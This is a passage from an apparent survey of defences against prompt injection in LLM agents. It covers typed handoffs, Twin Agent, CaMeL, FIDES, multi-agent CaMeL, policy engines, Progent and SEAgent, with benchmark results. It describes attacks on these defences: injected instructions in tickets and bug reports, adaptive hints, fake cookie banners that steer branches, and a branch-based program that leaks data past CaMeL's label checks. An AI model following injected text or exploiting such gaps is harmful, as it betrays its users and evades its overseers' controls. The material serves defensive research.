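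Bug fixing was much harder. Jacob and colleagues used 180 cases from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real problems that users reported in open-source software. Anyone can submit such a report, and the attacker added an instruction to create an unrelated file. In the divided version, the reader studied the report and the code and returned the bug's category, the likely size of the repair, and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each entry in the list had a file number, a first and last line, and a role, such as "region suspected to contain the bug".

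A separate planning model, which had not seen the report, wrote three repair plans from this handoff. Another model, which had seen the report, compared the plans but could return only the number of the best one. The final agent then repaired a clean copy of the code using the handoff and the chosen plan.

The ordinary agent fixed about 123 of the 180 bugs and the divided one 81, so the defence reduced successful repairs by about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to the reports, whose wording often matters for the repair. For example, a handoff can identify lines 40 to 60 of a file as a display problem, but it has no field for recording that the user expected the day to come before the month. The final agent receives the location of the problem but has to guess the correct behaviour. For comparison, Jacob and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025,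 fixed 48.0% of SWE-bench Lite without any defence. The schema also took considerable testing to design, so a company can't expect to get a good one on the first try.

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) tested separating the agents and reformatting the text, individually and together, against 649 attacks that had all worked on a single agent running GPT-5 mini. When the researchers only reformatted the text as JSON, a notation for structured data, 14.18% of the attacks still worked. When they only separated the agents, two attacks (0.31%) worked, and with both measures none did. Separation was the more effective measure, at least against attacks that nobody had adapted to it. JSON on its own is also a weaker restriction than Jacob and colleagues' types, because a JSON field can contain free text unless the schema forbids it.

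### How much a handoff can carry

The size of a handoff limits how much an attacker can communicate to the planner. If the fields allow $N$ different combinations, the handoff carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. A topic with 8 possible values and a boolean allow $8 \times 2 = 16$ combinations, or 4 bits, so even an attacker with complete control of the reader can send the planner only 16 different messages. The support company could test what the planner does with every possible message, which would be impossible with free text.

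Arrays grow quickly. An array of $n$ elements with $k$ possible values each allows $k^n$ combinations and carries $n \log_2 k$ bits:

| Contents of the handoff | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A topic out of 8 and a boolean | 16 | 4 |
| Two scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 |
| Five meeting times from 63 slots | About 992 million | 29.9 |
| 100 integers from 0 to 255 | $2^{800}$ | 800 |

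The last row has the right type but is no longer safe, because computers commonly store letters as numbers in that range. An array of 100 such integers can spell out a 100-character sentence, which a capable model might decode. Jacob and colleagues therefore limit arrays to a small maximum length. With a limit of three elements, the attacker could spell at most three characters.

A single integer also needs a limit, because Jacob and colleagues' definition allows any whole number, and a number with 240 digits carries almost as much information as the array of 100. Their shopping agent avoids this by limiting its scores to between 0 and 10. Handoffs also add up if the planner keeps them all in its context, so 200 handoffs of 4 bits each make 800 bits. The support company could prevent this by starting every ticket with a fresh context.

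### When a well-typed value is false

A small handoff from the reader to the planner leaves no room for instructions, but a single false value can still do harm. Suppose the company gives the support agent a tool for refunds, and the pasted message causes the reader to set the field for a duplicate charge to true. The value has the right type, and the planner issues a refund that nobody is owed. The attacker has selected one of the actions the planner could already take, without giving it a new instruction.

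Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this and exclude misinformation from the attacks they defend against. They argue that it differs from prompt injection because the planner still performs its original task. This distinction is reasonable for research, but it matters less to a company that has lost money because of misinformation.

How far a false value can steer the planner depends on the task. In the shopping agent, one dishonest review among many hardly moves the median, although a seller who wrote most of the reviews would control it. A false handoff could do more damage in the bug-fixing agent. If the reader wrongly reported the password-checking code as faulty, the final agent might weaken it while trying to fix it. Jacob and colleagues describe the resulting patch as guaranteed to be safe, but they tested only whether the agent created the attacker's extra file, not how often a false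 handoff leads to a harmful repair.

The same problem arises in commercial use. ConductorOne's *Splitting AI Agents to Contain Prompt Injection* describes agents that approve or deny employees' requests for access to company systems. A reader model usually converts the employee's written reason into one of a fixed set of choices, so a plea for immediate approval becomes a note that the employee considers the request urgent. The employee can still lie about the urgency. Sometimes the reader instead passes on a cleaned-up summary, which is free text and lacks the protection of fixed choices. ConductorOne, which sells the product, gives no measurements of how well the split works.

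The support company can treat the reader's values as claims and have ordinary code check the important ones. Before issuing a refund, the runtime could check the database for two payments of the same invoice. If it finds only one, the incorrect boolean has no effect.

The company could also stop the bank fraud by not letting the model that reads messages write the reply. For an agent that screens job applicants, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the planner write a template with blanks for values such as years of experience. The support agent could choose a template for invoice questions, and the runtime could fill in the dates and amounts from the company's own records. At worst, the attacker could make the agent choose the wrong template. The replies would be stiffer, and an employee would have to answer any question that no template fits.

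### Twin Agent

Designing a handoff for every job is laborious, and the bug-fixing study shows that even a careful one can lose a lot of useful information. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, July 2026) therefore lets the reader send the planner a little free text. The reader, called the *Explore Agent*, sees the untrusted content and everything the planner has done so far. At each step it may send the planner, called the *Safe Agent*, a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters about what to do next. Because it can see what is already in the planner's context, it needs to send only what is missing.

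Another model checks each hint for signs of injection and blocks suspicious ones. The planner's instructions also include a reminder that hints are untrusted background information, not commands. Developers can add this arrangement to an existing agent without designing a schema for each job.

The two studies of bug fixing show what the planner gains from each increase in information. Both used GPT-5.2 and cases from SWE-bench Lite, but Hu and colleagues used 232 cases and a different agent, so small differences between the studies' results mean little.

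| What the planner learns from the bug report | Bugs fixed | Success of fixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Hu and colleagues) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A typed handoff (Jacob and colleagues) | 45.0% | 0.0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters (Hu and colleagues) | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| The whole report (Hu and colleagues) | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| The whole report (Jacob and colleagues) | 68.3% | 98.9% |

With hints, the divided agent fixed as many bugs as the ordinary one, at about twice the cost. On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Twin Agent reduced attack success from 41.5% to 0.1%. Overall utility rose from 61.9% to 62.9%, but utility in the Slack environment fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

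A third benchmark, DecodingTrust-Agent, is closer to the support agent's work. Hu and colleagues tested Twin Agent on 60 tasks from the benchmark that involve customer records and finance. It reduced the attack success rate from 10.0% to 3.3% with GPT-5.2 and from 26.7% to 3.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two attacks still worked against each model, even though nobody had adapted them to the defence.

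Hu and colleagues also built an adaptive attack on the bug-fixing agent. An attacking model first spent up to 100 rounds improving a short hint that might persuade the planner to do harm. The researchers then added text to the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy the hint word for word. Tested on that step alone, the Explore Agent copied the hint every time. In the full runs, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 cases, and the planner carried out the attacker's action in 11 of those (4.7% of all cases).

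The researchers reran the 11 successful attacks five times each and none succeeded again, so they attribute the successes to randomness in the model's output. This is only mildly reassuring, because at a success rate of 4.7% per report, 15 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, though the reruns suggest that the true rate may be lower.

The protection that typed handoffs give against injected instructions doesn't depend on which model the company uses. Hu and colleagues say that Twin Agent has no such guarantee. It relies on the assumption that a short text can't both get past the detector and mislead the planner. They base this on their experience that only long injections fool the strongest recent models. A text of 100 printable characters can hold up to 657 bits, compared with 4 in the support agent's small handoff. In their experiments, longer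 hints improved utility but also made attacks more successful. If the support company adopted Twin Agent and later switched to a cheaper model, it would have to find out again how short a hint must be.

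## Tracking the origin of data up to the tool call

A narrow handoff protects the planner's choice of tool calls, but not the values that go into them. Suppose a customer has lost her invoice and her ticket asks for a copy to be sent to a new email address. The employee tells the agent to send it there. The planner decides to read the ticket, have the reader find the address, look up the invoice and email it. But the message pasted below the customer's question contains another address and is worded so that the reader picks that one. The agent then makes the calls the employee wanted, but emails the invoice to the attacker.

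The planner can't detect the mistake, because the address is in an opaque variable. The runtime could detect it if it kept a record of where each value came from and who may receive it. *Information-flow control* attaches this record to every value as a label, computes the label of each new value from the labels of the values used to produce it, and checks the labels before each tool call. The mathematics dates from a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning.

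### Labels and the rules for combining them

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts. The *integrity* part is either trusted or untrusted. The *confidentiality* part is the set of people who may read the value, called its *readers*. If a program computes a value $z$ from the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then $z$ is untrusted if any of the inputs is, and its readers are

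$$R(z) = R(x_1) \cap R(x_2) \cap \dots \cap R(x_n).$$

A value computed from several inputs is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, because that input may have influenced any part of the result. Only people allowed to read every input are allowed to read the result, because it may reveal any of them. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. When a language model produces the value, everything in the model's context counts as an input.

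The runtime can then apply two rules. It sends data $d$ to a set of recipients $Q$ only if every recipient is one of the data's readers, $Q \subseteq R(d)$. It carries out a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the model chose that action in a context without untrusted data.

The support company might label its data as follows:

| Value | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the ticket | Untrusted | Customer C-1042, support staff |
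| Invoices of C-1042 | Trusted | Customer C-1042, support staff |
| Invoices of C-1043 | Trusted | Customer C-1043, support staff |

Suppose the reader drafts a reply from the ticket and the invoices of C-1042. The draft is untrusted, and only C-1042 and the support staff may read it. If the planner tries to send it to the address on her account, the runtime allows the call because that address belongs to C-1042. If the planner tries to send the invoice to the address from the ticket, the runtime denies the call because it has no record that the address belongs to someone who may read the invoice. It would also deny a reply to C-1042 that drew on the invoices of C-1043, since only the support staff may read both customers' invoices.

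The rule also blocks honest customers who have a new address. The label records that the address came from a ticket, not whether it is true, so an employee would have to confirm it. As Costa and colleagues point out, the rule about readers limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't stop it by itself. Anyone may read the company's price list, so a hijacked agent could still send it to thousands of strangers unless the company also required the recipient's address to be trusted.

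Labels help less against the bank fraud, in which the pasted message supplies a false account number for the customer's payment. The runtime can track where the number came from only while it is a separate value. Once the reader writes it into a reply, the whole reply has one label, the same label a legitimate reply would have. To catch the fraud, the company could give `send_email` a separate parameter for payment details and require a trusted value there.

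### From f-secure LLM to CaMeL

Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) described an early design of this kind, the f-secure LLM system, in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. Its planner writes one structured step at a time, a rule-based program executes the step, and a security monitor controls whether the planner can see the result. If the user wants a summary of an untrusted file, the monitor withholds the text from the planner, which has to refer to it as the output of an earlier step. Labels follow the data, so appending an outside medical study to a doctor's own notes makes the combined file untrusted.

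Wu and colleagues proved that an attacker can't influence the sequence of steps in their formal model. Costa and colleagues object that the working system still lets untrusted data affect the plan indirectly. Even the proof doesn't rule out the false address, because it covers which steps the system takes and not the data it processes in them.

CaMeL, Google DeepMind's system from 2025, covers both. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that it combines Willison's two models with labels on every value. For the lost invoice, the planner might write this program (simplified):

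```
ticket  = read_ticket(8812)
address = ask_reader("Where should the copy go?", ticket)
invoice = query_customer_db(ticket.customer_id, "invoices")
send_email(to=address, body=invoice)
```

CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. The planner reads the employee's request and writes the whole program before any tool runs. It has to use a restricted form of Python, without open-ended loops for example, so that CaMeL can follow every value.
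2. An *interpreter*, a program that executes code line by line, calls `read_ticket`. It labels the result with its sources and its readers. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although Hardy's capabilities give access to a resource and CaMeL's only describe a value.
3. The reader extracts an address from the ticket. The interpreter stores the address with a label showing that it came from the ticket.
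4. Before running `send_email`, the interpreter calls the policy for that tool. A policy is an ordinary Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns a decision with a reason. Here it finds that the recipient isn't one of the invoice's readers and denies the call.

Policies can differ from tool to tool. The policy for changing a password in AgentDojo's simulated bank checks only that the new password came from a trusted source.

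### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

If the labels and policies are right, a call that breaks a policy can't run, however cleverly the attacker words the ticket. The usual attack success rate is therefore less informative for CaMeL than for a model trained to resist injections. It is harder to tell how much ordinary work CaMeL still allows.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks without any attacks, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model. Their counts give the following picture:

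| Environment | Tasks | Completed | Plan didn't do the job | Blocked by a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 40 | 28 | 5 | 7 |
| Slack | 21 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Travel agency | 20 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Bank | 16 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| All | 97 | 49 | 22 | 26 |

CaMeL completed only half of the tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues expect stronger models to reduce the 22 failures caused by poor plans, which is plausible because Haiku is a small model. A stronger model would help with the 26 blocked tasks only if it could find another plan that the policies allow. The result for the bank agrees with *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), which reports that switching on the policy checks halves the share of banking tasks CaMeL completes.

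Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that such defences can prevent agents from completing up to 30% of AgentDojo's tasks and also increase token use. But they consider the usual comparison unfair because the agent with policy checks has to finish the task without help, while the undefended agent may send mail and move money without anyone's approval. In practice, a careful company would require an employee to approve those actions.

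### Leaks through branches

Labels follow data from one value to the next, but a program can also reveal a secret through the actions it takes. Suppose a plan sends an outsider an email saying "hello" only if an invoice exceeds £10,000. The word "hello" is public, but the outsider can learn something about the invoice from whether the email arrives.

CaMeL catches this simple case. The condition depends on a private value, so the interpreter treats everything inside the branch as dependent on that value too, and refuses to send the email. Garby and colleagues show that a slightly longer program gets around the check. Adapted to the invoice, it looks like this:

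```
large = True
flag = True
if invoice.amount > 10000:
    flag = False
if flag:
    large = False
if large:
    send_email(to=outsider, body="hello")
```

If the invoice is for £20,000, the program sets `flag` to false, and the interpreter marks `flag` as private. The second condition is now false, so the program skips the line that would change `large`. CaMeL updates a variable's label only in a branch that it executes, so `large` is still public, and the email goes out. If the invoice is for £500, `flag` stays true, `large` becomes false, and no email goes out. The outsider can tell which amount it was by whether the email arrives, although every label looked correct. Computer scientists have known about this type of leak for decades.

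A second leak is outside the interpreter. When CaMeL's policy blocks a program, an ordinary loop around the interpreter tries again, and that loop doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. One bit rarely matters, but the loop can repeat, and sixteen well-chosen attempts would reveal any whole number below 65,536.

These leaks are less alarming for the support agent than they sound, because the attacker's text never reaches the planner, so he can't simply tell it to write a program like the one above. But a plan written for a legitimate request can still leak data by accident. For example, the employee might ask the agent to notify a debt collector about any customer who owes more than a certain amount.

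Garby and colleagues propose LLMbda, a small programming language that labels both values and conversations with a model. They used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that the labels account for all influence of one value on another, except what someone can infer from whether a program finishes. Developers have to write an explicit step to treat an untrusted value as trusted, so reviewers can find it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent always ran with its checks on and did about as well as CaMeL with its policies off. Attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. This is a good result from one of AgentDojo's four environments, the one where CaMeL lost half its tasks when its policies were on.

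### FIDES

CaMeL's planner has to plan for every case before it has seen any data. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one call at a time and see as much data as it safely can. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with the label of the planner's context. It shows the planner any field that wouldn't change the context's label and hides the others in variables. The support agent's planner could therefore see the ticket's number and arrival time, but not the customer's text.

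The planner can use hidden values as in Willison's design, or it can *inspect* one, which means reading it in full. After that, its context is untrusted, and the runtime refuses any action that requires a trusted context. This doesn't affect an employee who only wants the ticket summarised. If she wants the agent to do whatever the ticket requires, the planner can inspect the ticket to find out what that is, but the runtime may then refuse the action.

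FIDES can avoid this for small answers, using an approach similar to the typed handoffs described earlier. The label can include the value's type, and a policy may accept a yes or no from an untrusted source because it carries only one bit. Garby and colleagues object that nobody looking at a particular run can tell whether such an exception was harmless. Costa and colleagues didn't use the exception in their tests.

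They also decided not to track leaks through branches. They argue that to prevent those leaks, FIDES would have to forbid almost every call with a publicly visible effect once the agent had read anything secret. A support agent, for example, could not send replies after looking up a customer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody attacked:

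| Agent | Office suite | Travel | Bank | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent that has to obey the same checks, but its completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent without any checks. This is partly because GPT-4o often confused the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and with the checks off, FIDES came within 6.3% of the ordinary agent.

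The rest of the loss comes from the tasks themselves. About 44% of the banking tasks, such as paying a bill according to the instructions in a file, depend on untrusted text. Once the planner has read the file, it is no longer allowed to make payments. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended, and they are right that the file could contain an attacker's account number. But a company that bought an agent to pay its bills would still need another way to pay them.

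Attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its checks off, and never with them on. The last figure excludes three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successes but Costa and colleagues dismissed after review. Across all the agents they tested, the dismissed cases included actions that the policies permit and attacks that change only the wording of a message, not what the agent does. A false account number in a reply to the right customer would be such an attack. The result therefore means that no attack broke the policies, but it does not rule out harm to the user.

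### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents work through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing instead of named tools. A policy for `send_email` is easy to understand, but a click at a given point might open a menu or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. The planner also has to see the screen to know where to click, and the screen may contain an attacker's text.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. Their planner never sees the screen. Before the agent starts, it writes a program with branches for everything it expects might happen, such as a cookie banner or a browser that is already open. At each branch, a reader describes the screen, and a further call to a quarantined model compares the description with what the planner expected and returns true or false. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. These plans are far longer than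 the ones CaMeL writes for AgentDojo:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the adapted agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Some small open models improved by up to 19%, perhaps because the planning method gave them a structure they lacked. Foerster and colleagues count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so a user who gets only one attempt should expect a lower success rate.

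The attacker can't add a step to the plan, but he can influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The plan already has a branch for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. In another, small changes to an advertisement's pixels mislead the model that reads the screen. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code, or asking a second model, can catch some of these tricks, but both defences are again probabilistic. The support company would do better to keep using named tools wherever its systems offer them.

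### Several agents working together

Larger companies often divide work among agents, with one agent instructing the others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that the whole system can be unsafe even if every agent runs CaMeL.

They built a coordinating agent, an agent that could query a database, and an agent that could send messages. The user asked the coordinator to message a colleague, Julie, on Slack with a summary of all job applicants. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent treated the database's contents as untrusted and followed their plans. But the coordinator then put the summary in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated any request as coming from its user, so its planner read the attacker's instruction as trusted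 text and added an email to its plan.

The label was lost when the data passed from one agent to the next. Peters-Gill and colleagues' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions that contain only trusted text, and the other carries labelled data, which the receiving planner can use as a variable but can't read. They tested it with five models on an extended version of AgentDojo. The attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

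The improvement from 0.2% to zero is small, and most of the benchmark's attacks evidently didn't exploit the gap. The demonstration is more persuasive than the average, because an attacker who knows how a company's agents are connected would target that gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without policies, so the figures measure only the protection of the plans. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest with the strongest models.

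### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call just before it runs, so a long plan may run for some time before its last step fails. Its policies also apply to only one call at a time. The support company might want a rule that the agent must check the database for two payments before it refunds a duplicate charge, or that it must close or pass on every ticket it opens. The second rule is especially hard for CaMeL to enforce, because no single call breaks it.

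CaMeLoT checks such rules on the planner's program before any tool runs. It turns the program into a diagram of all the states the program can pass through, with labels for the values, and writes the rules in a logic that can express "always", "until" and "eventually". A *model checker* then searches all possible paths through the diagram for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT sends a description of that path to the planner, which can correct its program and try again.

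Some facts are only available while the agent is working, such as who has access to a file at that moment, so CaMeLoT could fully reproduce only 22 of the 28 policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo's tools. CaMeL still has to enforce the other six. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops, which can make it reject a safe plan. In the test on 97 tasks, both systems blocked the same 17, but CaMeLoT did so before making any tool calls.

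Nikolaou and colleagues then wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as getting human approval before disconnecting a computer, and made one unsafe plan for each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result mostly confirms that the two systems check different things.

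### Who writes the labels and policies

All of these systems depend on someone deciding in advance which data to trust and what each tool may do with it. CaMeL needs 28 policies for tools that change something and labelling rules for 46 read-only functions to cover AgentDojo's four small simulated workplaces. A real company has more tools, and its staff and systems keep changing.

Benchmarks make labelling look easier than it is. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. They did this to get a clear baseline, but it made the labels correct by construction. The support company has no such list of attacks. It might label everything in its customer database as trusted because it owns the database, and forget that customers fill in the notes field themselves. An attacker's text in that field would then reach the planner with a trusted label, and all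 later checks would rely on that label.

Readers can be hard to determine too. FIDES infers the readers of an email from its sender and recipients, although one of them may have since forwarded it to others. A label that lists too few readers blocks legitimate work, and one that lists too many allows a leak. Costa and colleagues consider letting an injection detector upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted. They warn that this can weaken the guarantee, and the warning seems justified because such detectors have failed against adapted attacks.

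Policies also don't transfer well between settings. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) compared several defences but left CaMeL out of one benchmark because CaMeL's interpreter and benchmark-specific policies couldn't be carried over without replacing the core of the defence. Foerster and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, as did Peters-Gill and colleagues. That is reasonable for research on plans, but the newest results therefore provide little evidence of how well labels protect arguments, which is the labels' purpose.

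### How often the agent has to ask

When a policy denies a call, the company can let an employee approve it. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured how many approvals an agent needs. They compared agents on AgentDojo without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every request. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies and tries to find a plan that satisfies them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the results were as follows:

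| Agent | Approvals over all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels save work, because the agent has to ask for approval only when it can't show that a call is safe. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks (75.7% against 73.2%). The approval counts leave out failed tasks. In most of those, the agent kept trying calls that the policies denied, so a real employee would see more requests than the table shows.

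Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of untrusted text, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals, but a mistaken endorsement can do more harm than a mistaken approval. An employee who approves a single email to C-1042 risks only that email, whereas if she endorses the whole ticket after a quick look, the planner treats the attacker's pasted message as though she had written it herself. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would spot an attack when asked, and leave the design of the question to future work.

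### Adoption

In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar wrote that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or Willison's two-model pattern. He named Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI, and added that no version of CaMeL was ready for production use.

ConductorOne's access-approval agents, which separate reading from deciding, are a partial exception, but they do one narrow job and the company doesn't claim that they track labels. Other evidence fits McKerchar's account but doesn't prove it. In November 2026, *Evolution Under Fire* ran CaMeL from its original research code, changing only the name of the model. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's creators, now works at AI Sequrity Company and contributed to both the computer-use and the multi-agent studies, so there is some commercial interest in developing the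 design further.

The published results suggest why vendors hesitate. A general-purpose agent has to work with tools and data that its vendor has never seen, so the vendor can't write the labels and policies for its customers. The vendor would also have to explain to customers why the agent suddenly refuses to pay a bill. The support company has only four tools and knows what each one is for, so it could write its policies in a few days, but it would have to build and maintain the interpreter itself.

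## Checking each tool call against a policy

CaMeL's interpreter tracks every value through a program so that its policies can test where the value came from. The support company could start with something much simpler, a *policy engine*, which is deterministic code outside the model that allows or denies each tool call. It sits between an ordinary agent and its tools, so the same model can keep reading tickets and choosing calls. An attacker may still take control of that model, but the runtime carries out only the calls the rules permit.

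### When a policy engine is a security boundary

A policy engine protects the company only if every tool call has to pass through it. Some agents come with built-in tools, such as one for running code, and a hijacked model can use any tool that bypasses the engine.

The model also must not be able to change the rules or the facts those rules rely on. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents, lets the agent propose calls but not edit the policy, register values for the rules to use, or issue approvals.

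Finally, the engine has to deny any call that no rule allows. An engine that blocks only listed calls has the same weakness as Hardy's lists of forbidden files, which go out of date. If the company adds a tool and forgets to write a rule for it, an engine that denies by default will block the tool, and an employee will soon report the problem.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) sets similar conditions and adds some practical ones. The same input should always produce the same decision, which rules out using a language model in the check. The engine should deny calls when it can't load its policy, since otherwise an attacker could bypass it by making it fail. It should also write a signed log entry for every decision.

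### A policy for the support agent

Suppose the employee asks the agent to answer ticket 8812. Before the model runs, the runtime looks up which account submitted the ticket and stores that customer's number and email address where the model can't change them. The policy could then be:

```
allow read_ticket        if ticket_id == 8812
allow query_customer_db  if customer_id == verified.customer_id
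allow send_email         if to == verified.email
deny  everything else
```

The message pasted into the ticket takes control of the model, which makes one call for the employee's task and two for the attacker:

| Tool call | What the engine compares | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `query_customer_db` for C-1042 | The number matches the verified customer | Allow |
| `query_customer_db` for C-1043 | The number is a different customer's | Deny |
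| `send_email` to the attacker's address | The address isn't the one on the account | Deny |

No rule mentions `fetch_url`, so the engine also denies any attempt to reach the cloud metadata service. If `send_email` has a separate CC field, the company needs a condition on that field too, or the attacker can have the email copied to himself.

A task-scoped token would also stop the lookup of C-1043, and the database would enforce it even if a call bypassed the policy engine. The policy engine can check things that a login rarely covers, such as the recipient of an email.

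### Progent

The company can write this policy by hand because the agent does one job. A general-purpose assistant gets a different request every time, and nobody can write rules for all of them in advance. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the rules for each request.

A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, require a value from a list or match a text pattern. The engine checks the rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and blocks the call if no rule applies. Each rule can also specify whether, after a refusal, the runtime stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error message that tells the agent to continue with the original task by other means.

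The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before any untrusted text arrives. That policy may be too narrow to complete the task. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, so the first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The agent then needs permission to read the messages and post the summary. But one of those messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, and a request for permission to do that would reach Progent in the same way.

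Progent handles updates in three steps:

1. A model decides whether the latest call could make an update necessary. It sees the request and the call but not the result, so injected text can't influence this decision.
2. If an update may be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
3. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, compares the new policy with the old one.

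If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the old policy $P$ allows, and $P'$ is the new policy, the solver tests whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

If the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise someone has to approve it. Replacing Alice with the attacker as the only permitted recipient would need approval, although the number of recipients stays the same. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, a property that Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

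On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. On the ASB benchmark, it reduced it from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same on both. The researchers automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. This tests the whole system harshly, but it also means that the solver's check stopped none of them. The low rates show that GPT-4o wrote good policies and rarely proposed bad updates. On AgentDojo, the first policy without updates reduced attack success to 2.5%, and careful human review of updates reduced it to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so that review would not take much time.

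Shi and colleagues also tried three attacks adapted to Progent, including text that told the policy-writing model to permit the attacker's tools. These raised attack success only slightly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) still objects that malicious tool results may cause an update to loosen the policy. The solver can detect such a change, but it can't prevent a person from approving it.

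Progent can hold general rules for all tasks, and a permission in those rules overrides the rules for a particular task. In the AgentDojo test, the general rules allowed harmless tools that only read data. If the support company added `query_customer_db` to these tools, the engine would allow the lookup of C-1043 even if the ticket's own policy forbade it. Progent can also run as a proxy, which requires no changes to the agent's code, but the proxy can't check built-in tools, so it isn't a security boundary for them.

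### SEAgent

Progent's rules test the arguments of a call. SEAgent, published in January 2026, also tests what the agent did before the call. Ji, Wu and colleagues, in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built it around a broad definition of *privilege escalation*. Let $T_q$ be the smallest set of tool calls and messages between agents that fulfils a user's request $q$. Any action $\tau \notin T_q$ is privilege escalation. This includes both serious actions, such as opening a stranger's front door, and minor ones, such as looking up one record more than the request requires.

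Nobody knows $T_q$ in advance, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge, so SEAgent approximates it with rules about kinds of tools. This is a form of *mandatory access control*, in which an administrator sets rules that programs can't override. Each tool has five labels, which record what it acts on (local data, an external service or a physical device), what it does (read, write or execute), how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is personal.

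While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph with the users, agents, tools and document databases as nodes and an arrow for each flow of information. A rule describes a path through this graph. One of the published rules denies a call if unfiltered text from an external tool has reached the agent making it and the call would write or execute something of at least moderate sensitivity.

The design covers five kinds of attack:

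- a malicious user types instructions to the agent;
- a tool returns injected instructions;
- a document database contains them;
- an untrusted agent misuses a tool itself;
- an untrusted agent persuades a trusted one to use a tool for it.

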